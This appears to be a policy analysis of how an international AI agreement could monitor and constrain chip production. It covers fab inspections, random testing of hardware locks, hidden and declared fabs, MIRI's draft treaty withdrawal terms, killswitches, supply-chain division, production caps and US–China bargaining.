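Aarne and Petrie propose registering fabs and some kinds of chipmaking machine. Inspectors would make random visits to check that fabs were not making unregistered AI chips and that each machine was still on its registered production line. A missing lithography machine could point to a hidden fab. ASML's sales records would give inspectors a good starting list, but machines that China has begun to build for itself would be on the register only if China declared them or admitted inspectors to the factory.

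Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that there are fewer than 20 fabs for cutting-edge AI chips. They rate fab monitoring by inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits as highly feasible within a year. This rating means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and it assumes governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

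Ansari warns that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, but the labour needed for fabs looks manageable. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping one representative of each major bloc on site at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so two blocs could staff 20 fabs with about 200 inspectors. However, one person cannot watch 2,000 machines, so cameras and production records would have to do most of the monitoring.

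Companies may object more to the access than to the cost. A fab's process is among its owner's most valuable secrets, and an inspector who learned enough about it could help another state build its own fab. Missile inspectors could learn what they needed at the factory gate. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to count them inside the plant. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing production data that protect trade secrets, but finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

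Besides counting finished chips, inspectors also need to know what happened to the many dies that fail. Suppose a fab makes enough working dies for a million Ascend 950 chips a year, at a yield of 35 per cent. If inspectors believed the yield was 33 per cent, they would miss enough working dies for about 57,000 chips, or nearly 30,000 H100-equivalents. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Inspectors would probably have to account for rejected dies in the same way.

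Memory and packaging would give inspectors a second way to count chips. Each H100 needs five stacks of HBM, so 10,000 missing processors would be of little use without 50,000 stacks and a packaging plant to join them. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* recommends monitoring HBM production, the fabrication of processor dies and every later step, along with important inputs such as EUV machines. It also argues that inspectors could easily recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their matrix-multiplication circuits.

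A count based on HBM would miss half of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, because they use slower memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more cautious about identifying chips. It acknowledges that their outward appearance reveals little about their function, and leaves the definitions and monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

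Inspectors could also look at chip designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests enlisting the companies that sell chip-design software and the chipmakers that give designers the technical files for each manufacturing process. These companies would serve only legitimate organisations doing permitted work. This might expose a foreign customer preparing an unlocked chip. It would help less against a state whose own chipmaker supplies the files, or one that already has the design of an older chip without a lock.

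Once chips leave the plant, other checks apply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to verify where chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which could be in place in about a year. These checks cover only chips that someone has already recorded, so they depend on an honest count at the fab.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight existing proposals and found that six included some tracking of chip production, but only three included fab inspections.

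### Testing one chip in a thousand

A device can have a lock that is faulty or deliberately weakened. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that independent testers examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. The testers would feed the devices unexpected inputs, trigger the self-disabling mechanism and compare detailed images of the silicon with the approved design.

Suppose a state slips 1,000 compromised devices into production. Each has a 0.999 chance of avoiding the sample, so the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 0.368. The chance that testers pick at least one is

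1 − 0.999^1000 = 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

or about 63 per cent. (The footnote that gives this formula mislabels it as the chance that testers pick *none*.) Larger batches are much easier to catch:

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

This is reassuring about frontier training, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but much less so about theft, because one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

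The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every compromised device they test. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 would fall to 39 per cent. Testing three devices in a thousand, with perfect recognition, would raise the chance to 95 per cent, but for Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 5.9 million chips, it would mean testing about 17,700 chips instead of 5,900. Some of this work may not be practical yet. Ansari describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose strictest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, and reports that its designers do not yet consider that level feasible.

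No formula can determine how much risk to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

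Sampling covers only the chips that enter the inspected supply, so it would not find chips from a hidden fab. Sampling at a declared fab would end when the state withdrew and sent the inspectors home.

### Could a state hide a fab?

An AI agreement would need separate methods for inspecting declared sites and searching for secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes this division for states without nuclear weapons. They declare their nuclear material and where it is, inspectors check those declarations, and other measures deal with undeclared facilities.

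Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical components such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years. They consider a secret supply chain very difficult to build, partly because only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication. Members could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues like such methods because they need little new technology, but note that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers should be more likely to expose a secret fab than a secret data centre, since a fab needs far more specialists and suppliers.

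China's EUV project suggests that this kind of secrecy is imperfect. The press reported on it before any official announcement, but only once a prototype existed, so outsiders may learn of such a project late.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a frontier fab is too large and complex to hide today. They expect fab controls to weaken as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to violate the agreement, because a state could then use a smaller, simpler fab. But that fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so they expect hidden data centres to become the main problem first.

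The weakening should be slower than the fall in the computing power needed for a violation. A state that needed a tenth as many chips would need a tenth as many wafers, but its fab could not be a tenth of the size, because it would still need nearly every type of machine. The weakening would be greater if older kinds of chip were good enough for a violation, since the state could make them without EUV lithography.

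A hidden fab would also be a strange choice while so many existing chips are hard to trace. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of an AI agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If that share applied to the 20 million or so frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, about 300,000 would remain unaccounted for. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have substantial uncertainty.

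Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, but expects tracking to become much harder if the supply chain spreads out. These assessments are not fully independent, because Barnett, Scher and Thiergart all wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Koopmanschap and Barten based their control regime on a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote.

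Scher and Thiergart worry that highly capable AI could open up new ways of making chips. Barnett thinks a method that needs no giant fab is unlikely in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. But human engineers developed those processes, so their history is a weaker guide now that AI does a growing share of research. The need for large numbers of precise machines still seems a strong barrier for the next few years.

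### The fab that everyone can see

A declared fab is a more serious problem than a hidden one because a state can build it lawfully, make compliant chips for years and pass every inspection. If the state then withdraws, it already has the machines, the staff and a working process. Inspectors can report that a state is acquiring the means to leave, but they cannot stop it from keeping them.

How much warning the others get depends on what they notice and when. The times below are for a state that can get the machines and materials it needs.

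| What other members see | Time until unlocked chips | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a new fab begins | 2–4.5 years to full volume | Jobs, protection against shortages |
| Machines arrive at a finished building | 1–2 years to full volume | Ordinary expansion |
| A state with a working AI chip fab withdraws | 4–12 months to the first chips | None |

A new fab is weak evidence that its owner is preparing to leave the agreement, because many states build fabs for other reasons. Suppose one in ten states with a chip industry is preparing to leave, and that all of these build fabs, as do eight in ten of the others. Seeing a new fab would then raise the probability that its owner is preparing to leave from 10 to only 12 per cent. A stockpile of several years' worth of spare parts would be stronger evidence. If six in ten of the states preparing to leave had one,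 but only one in ten of the others, finding a stockpile would raise the probability from 10 to 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why inspectors should probably watch for stockpiles of parts as closely as they watch for new fabs.

The warning is useful even when the motive is unclear. Inspectors would know roughly how many chips the fab could make, so other members could estimate how quickly its owner would recover after leaving. Those members could prepare their own unlocked designs, slow further sales of machines or start negotiating while the state still had something to lose. All of this gives them more time to respond. Inspections can also show that a rival is not expanding, which may stop a nervous government from building a fab because of a rumour.

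The warning helps only if the other members can respond in the time it gives them. The United States and its suppliers could respond to a Chinese fab without building new ones. They could take the locks off chips they already make, and their output would soon far exceed China's. An agreement that froze chip production would weaken their position. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists verified shutdowns of fabs, which other states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. A member that had closed its fabs would have to recruit staff and get idle machines working again before it could respond, so it might refuse to close them, or insist on reopening them at the first sign of construction elsewhere.

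A warning is most likely to prompt more building in states that have some chip industry but could not respond quickly with it. If such a state needs four years to build a fab and its rival will finish one in two, it would fall behind by waiting for proof of the rival's intentions. It would have to start building on suspicion alone, which would then alarm the rival. States with no chip industry would more likely look for a protector or a second supplier.

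A state that wants a fab for ordinary reasons can make it less alarming to other members by continuing to buy memory or chemicals from them and letting inspectors check that it holds only a few months' supply. The fab would still protect the state against a shortage of finished chips, but it could not run for long after the state withdrew unless those members kept supplying it.

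## Can an agreement make leaving costly for states that make their own chips?

An agreement could make leaving very costly for a chipmaking state such as South Korea, which relies on other countries for its security and for most of its chipmaking machines. It could do much less to keep the United States or China from leaving. Most of the proposed terms work only if the departing state cooperates or another power is willing to force it to comply, and few governments would risk war with a nuclear power over its chip factories.

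The most detailed terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. The draft agreement would ban large training runs as long as that danger lasts.

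### Rules on selling chips and chipmaking machines

Article VI would normally let members sell AI chips to one another, although officials would track every sale. Sales of chipmaking machines would need case-by-case approval from the agreement's Executive Council, which would first assess the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or withdraw from the agreement. Sales of chips or machines to non-members would normally be refused.

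The rule is stricter for chipmaking machines than for chips because a fab outlasts the chips it makes. Suppose a state buys 100,000 H100s and about a tenth of them fail each year. After five years, it has about 61,000 working chips. If it had instead bought machines that make 100,000 H100s a year, it would have about 390,000 and could keep making more.

The rule would mainly bind states that still need machines. SMIC would keep the DUV machines it has already imported, and TSMC would keep its EUV machines in Arizona. Enforcement should be fairly easy while so few companies make the machines, but it would weaken as China learned to build its own.

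The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and approve sales only by consensus. Article VI also covers sales within a member state. Read literally, it means ASML would need Beijing's consent to ship a machine to Arizona, and the Shanghai toolmaker Aishengna would need Washington's consent to supply SMIC. Each government could stop the other's fabs from expanding, so they would probably trade approvals. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Beijing would then have a veto over new machines for TSMC.

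Article VI also has a gap. It places no restrictions on members selling each other machines for making advanced chips other than AI chips, yet the same lithography machine can print both. A state could buy machines to make phone chips and use them to make AI chips after it left. The drafters leave the exact list of restricted equipment to an annex, which could cover every machine capable of making AI chips. But that would put much of the phone and laptop industry under the Council's control.

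Some terms differ in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Term | Website version | Paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states, mostly deciding by majority | The United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
| Limit on yearly AI chip production | None | The Council may set one |
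| Switching chips off remotely | Not listed | Possible if the Council cannot verify compliance |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice; the state gives up or disables its chips and chipmaking machines | The same |

The voting rules matter most for the two most powerful members, the United States and China. The Council decides whether a state has broken the agreement, and it can then call for sanctions or demand that the state give up AI hardware. A majority could rule against the United States or China under the website version, but either could block a ruling against itself under the paper's version. The paper's version would also prevent the Council from switching off either country's chips without that country's consent. This makes the paper's version weaker but much easier for the two countries to accept. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the two-member Council and allows that it may never add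 members.

### Giving up fabs on the way out

Article XV lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the other members ensure that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must send abroad or permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about what a well-funded university lab owns) and its machines for making advanced chips.

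The draft defines chips at 28 nanometres or finer as advanced, so even India's first large fab would count as an advanced fab. South Korea could lose most of Samsung's fabs by leaving, and probably SK hynix's memory plants as well. An importing state would lose only its chips. On paper, Article XV means that a producing state would lose far more by leaving than an importer would.

The AI agreement's drafters acknowledge that their withdrawal terms go further than any they found in past treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice and a statement of reasons.

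A state that leaves to build more powerful AI has an obvious reason to refuse to give up its fabs, because it needs them. Even a notice period is hard to enforce. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it withdrew in 2003, it claimed it owed only the one remaining day of notice. A working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2015) says the parties discussed in 2010 how to respond when a state breaks the treaty and then withdraws, but reached no conclusion.

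If a state kept its fabs, the other members would have to rely on Article XII. It lets any member respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes. The Council reviews the use of force only afterwards. It is unclear whether keeping a fab would justify force, since Article XII covers activities *aimed at* superintelligence.

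The drafters expect leaders who understand the danger to use force. But the military and cyber operations they cite as precedents targeted Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions. China seems very unlikely to bomb Arizona, or the United States to bomb Shanghai, over a missed deadline for dismantling fabs. The threat is more believable against South Korea, Japan or Taiwan, but the United States would have little need for force there, because it could threaten to withdraw its military protection.

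The year's notice would still be useful. Inspectors could stay until the year ended, and if the state had not begun dismantling its fabs after a few months, the other states would know to expect it to keep them. They would also have time to prepare unlocked chips of their own.

### Killswitches and chips kept abroad

Terms that take effect before a state decides to leave do not depend on its cooperation at the end. The drafters mention three in their notes on Article XV:

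- killswitches with which American and Chinese officials could permanently shut off each other's clusters;
- operating licences that need approval from several states;
- moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left.

They left all three out of the articles themselves because they wanted to keep deterrence to a minimum.

A killswitch is more dangerous than an operating licence because it acts immediately and nobody can undo it, whereas a state can see a licence running out and negotiate before it does. In a military crisis over Taiwan, each side would be tempted to use its killswitch first. Aarne and Petrie discuss a milder arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power through operating licences. They would not expect either side to do this regularly. The purpose would be to give the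 weaker side leverage to slow the stronger one down or obtain its technology.

Third-country siting needs no new chip technology, which is a great advantage while reliable hardware locks are still years away. The host country only has to control the building and its power supply. But siting chips abroad does not affect the owner's fabs. Suppose China had 4 million H100-equivalents, half of them abroad, and could make 1 million a year. If it lost the chips abroad, it would need just under three years to rebuild its stock, or about five if it lost them all. The United States could replace half its stock in about a year if its partners kept supplying it.

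Each side would probably keep well over half its chips at home, because neither would put military or intelligence computing in another country. The host country must also be able to resist pressure from the chips' owner. A Gulf state that relies on American weapons could hardly confiscate American chips. Negotiators could instead put each side's chips in a country friendlier with its rival, but the owner would then worry about spying and losing the chips in an unrelated dispute.

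### Dividing the supply chain between rivals

Aarne and Petrie suggest a supply chain that no bloc could run alone. Each bloc would lack at least one step, so if one left the agreement, the others could stop its fabs' production by withholding that step, without having to inspect the fabs or threaten force.

This could bind the United States as well as China, as long as the missing step was outside the whole American bloc. The size of the penalty would depend on which step was missing.

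| Missing step | Effect of a cut-off | How a state could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Stops expansion at once; output falls slowly | Buy extra machines and spare parts |
| Photoresist | Stops production when stocks run out | Only to a limited extent, because it does not keep well |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stops most high-end AI chips when stocks run out | Stockpile a year or two's supply |
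| Advanced packaging | Stops finished chips almost at once | Build its own plant |

Packaging would be the most effective of these in the short run, because a state cannot stockpile a service. Suppose China had the only plants that could package advanced AI chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have to close theirs, and the U.S. government would have to cancel packaging projects it now encourages. American engineers would still know how to package chips, so the United States could probably rebuild the plants within a few years, though that would be a serious delay in a race.

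The larger objection is that Beijing could threaten to stop packaging chips during a dispute over tariffs. A jointly owned plant in a neutral country would reduce this risk, though that country might face the same pressure as a country that hosts data centres.

Dividing the supply chain is compatible with the MIRI drafters' advice if each step has only a few plants and no bloc controls every step. The drafters advise keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries, where inspectors can watch it more easily.

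### Capping production

In the paper's version, Article VI lets the Council limit how many AI chips members make each year. Members could replace ageing chips and expand modestly but could not stockpile chips for a quick exit. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar limit on the total computing power in data centres. They note that tracking the supply chain would be enough to enforce this limit, without special hardware in the chips.

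However, a limit on output does not necessarily reduce capacity. If the world has about 44 million H100-equivalents and a tenth of them fail each year, members would need 4.4 million replacements a year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expected Nvidia alone to make in 2026. Fabs would probably use the spare capacity for phone and laptop chips, and a state that left could switch them back within months, so its exit cost would hardly change.

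A limit on capacity would have a much larger effect. The table uses the same failure rate and assumes that all of the departing state's old chips lock.

| Yearly capacity as a share of the old stock | Stock after five years | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, roughly enough to replace failures | 39% | Never quite |
| 17%, enough to replace every chip after six years | 66% | 9 years |
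| 50% | 197% | 2.2 years |

To get near the first two rows of the table, members would have to close production lines or convert them in a way that is hard to reverse. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging lines would be better choices for this than processor fabs. Their products have fewer uses outside AI, so closing some of those lines would do less damage to other industries.

Members would also have to divide the total, and the draft has no rule for doing so. If shares were based on present output, China would get less than 5 per cent. If China and the United States got equal shares, China could expand while American companies cut back. The same problem arose with warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan three tons of the largest ships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan, which could build its own warships, gave notice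 in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later.

The notes on If Anyone Builds It mention a more drastic option, a ban on making any new AI chips, in case members cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. The drafters think that if members also decommissioned their existing chips and fabs, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to attempt superintelligence. They chose to let production continue because everyday AI is valuable.

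### Restricting chip research

The MIRI draft would also restrict research on chips. The research listed in Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes advances in making AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones. Officials would decide which research to monitor and which to ban.

This could stop a state from developing the machines it needs for independent production. But it is unclear whether China's attempt to build an EUV machine would count as an advance, since ASML already sells one. If it did, China would have to accept a lasting disadvantage. Otherwise, China could keep catching up while the leading companies had to stand still.

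A research ban that froze chip technology would also help states that are slow to build an independent supply, because the chips they eventually made would not be out of date. The ban would therefore make independence harder to achieve but more valuable.

Officials could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside companies. The main AI chip companies and their suppliers employ about 900,000 people, although the drafters think only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. Much of the research also improves ordinary chips, so auditors would often struggle to tell which research to ban.

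### Sanctions and shared benefits

A state that makes its own chips can replace locked ones more easily than it can replace lost export markets. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from states outside the agreement and restrict the raw materials those states can buy for AI chips. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer ones would get technical help and money.

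Benefits matter because a state that gets few from an agreement has few to lose by leaving. Joyner (2012) made this point about Iran, which would lose little by leaving the NPT if it saw few benefits in membership.

Sanctions could be devastating for South Korea or Taiwan, which sell most of their chips abroad. Sanctions would be much harder to use against the United States or China, because many countries depend on trade with one or both, and each can veto sanctions in the United Nations Security Council. A government that expected AI to make it dominant might also accept years of lost trade.

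Sharing AI models has a different weakness. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could share its models irrevocably. That would make the offer more attractive, but a state that left the agreement would lose only future models. The prospect of losing those might still help keep a state that is behind in AI from leaving, but it would do little to deter the leader, because most of the shared models would be its own.

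### A fixed term instead of a high exit cost

Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that members cannot shut off one another's chips. Powerful states would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke questions how strongly this would motivate them. A good reputation is worth most to a state that still gains from trade, and a state with advanced AI might not gain much from trading with states that lack it.

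Finke's proposal gives states less reason to leave early. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw sooner, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a non-member suddenly obtaining enough chips to compete. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that had to wait longer to leave might fall behind. The MIRI draft's 12 months' notice, by contrast, would protect the remaining members from the one that leaves.

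Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could compete, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty let a party leave after a minimum term, and Japan used that right.

The fixed end date creates a problem with chip-producing states. Five years is about as long as an experienced company needs to build a fab in the United States. A state could start building when the agreement began and have the fab running when the limits expired, without breaking any rule. Finke acknowledges a similar problem with AI developers, who could spend the last years preparing to expand. A limit on new chipmaking capacity would help with both problems.

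Despite this problem, a fixed term may suit the United States and China better than Article XV. They might sign a five-year commitment when they would refuse a permanent one. They would also have less reason to cheat if they could leave openly in a few years. The other members would lose little by giving up a demand to dismantle fabs, since they probably could not enforce it.

### What the United States and China would want

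Neither the United States nor China would agree to depend on the other in 2026. The United States is subsidising fabs at home, and China has turned down useful Nvidia chips to avoid relying on them. Depending on a rival would be a bigger change for the United States, since China already relies on US allies.

A serious danger from AI could change their minds, but leading and lagging states would probably want different things in return. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise. A *balance-of-power guarantee* prevents any state from getting far ahead, for example by limiting everyone's computing power. A *sovereignty guarantee* lets the leader move ahead but commits it not to threaten other states, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees. Lagging states would press for a balance of power while they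 were still strong enough to bargain for it.

On this reasoning, Beijing would want limits on American AI and an end to export controls. It could offer to stop expanding its memory plants and to give up its EUV project. Washington would want inspections to confirm that China had stopped, and a promise that China would not use any production step it controlled as leverage in unrelated disputes. In return, the United States would give up its lead in AI, as the MIRI drafters concede.

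China's chip supply would be the hardest thing to negotiate. China would stop building its own industry only if it trusted others to keep selling to it, and after several years of changing export controls it has little reason to. A large reserve of chips inside China would reassure its government, but it would also make it easier for China to leave the agreement. The United States could instead deliver chips steadily and give China control over part of American production, such as a packaging step, so that the United States would also lose something if it stopped deliveries.

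A freeze on new chipmaking capacity would constrain both countries most if it came before other measures, while China still makes little high-bandwidth memory and the United States still sends most of its AI chips to Taiwan for packaging. MIRI imagines the two countries starting with joint declarations and chip tracking, then sharing information about their AI systems, and only later agreeing on binding limits. Both could build fabs, memory plants and packaging lines during those early stages.
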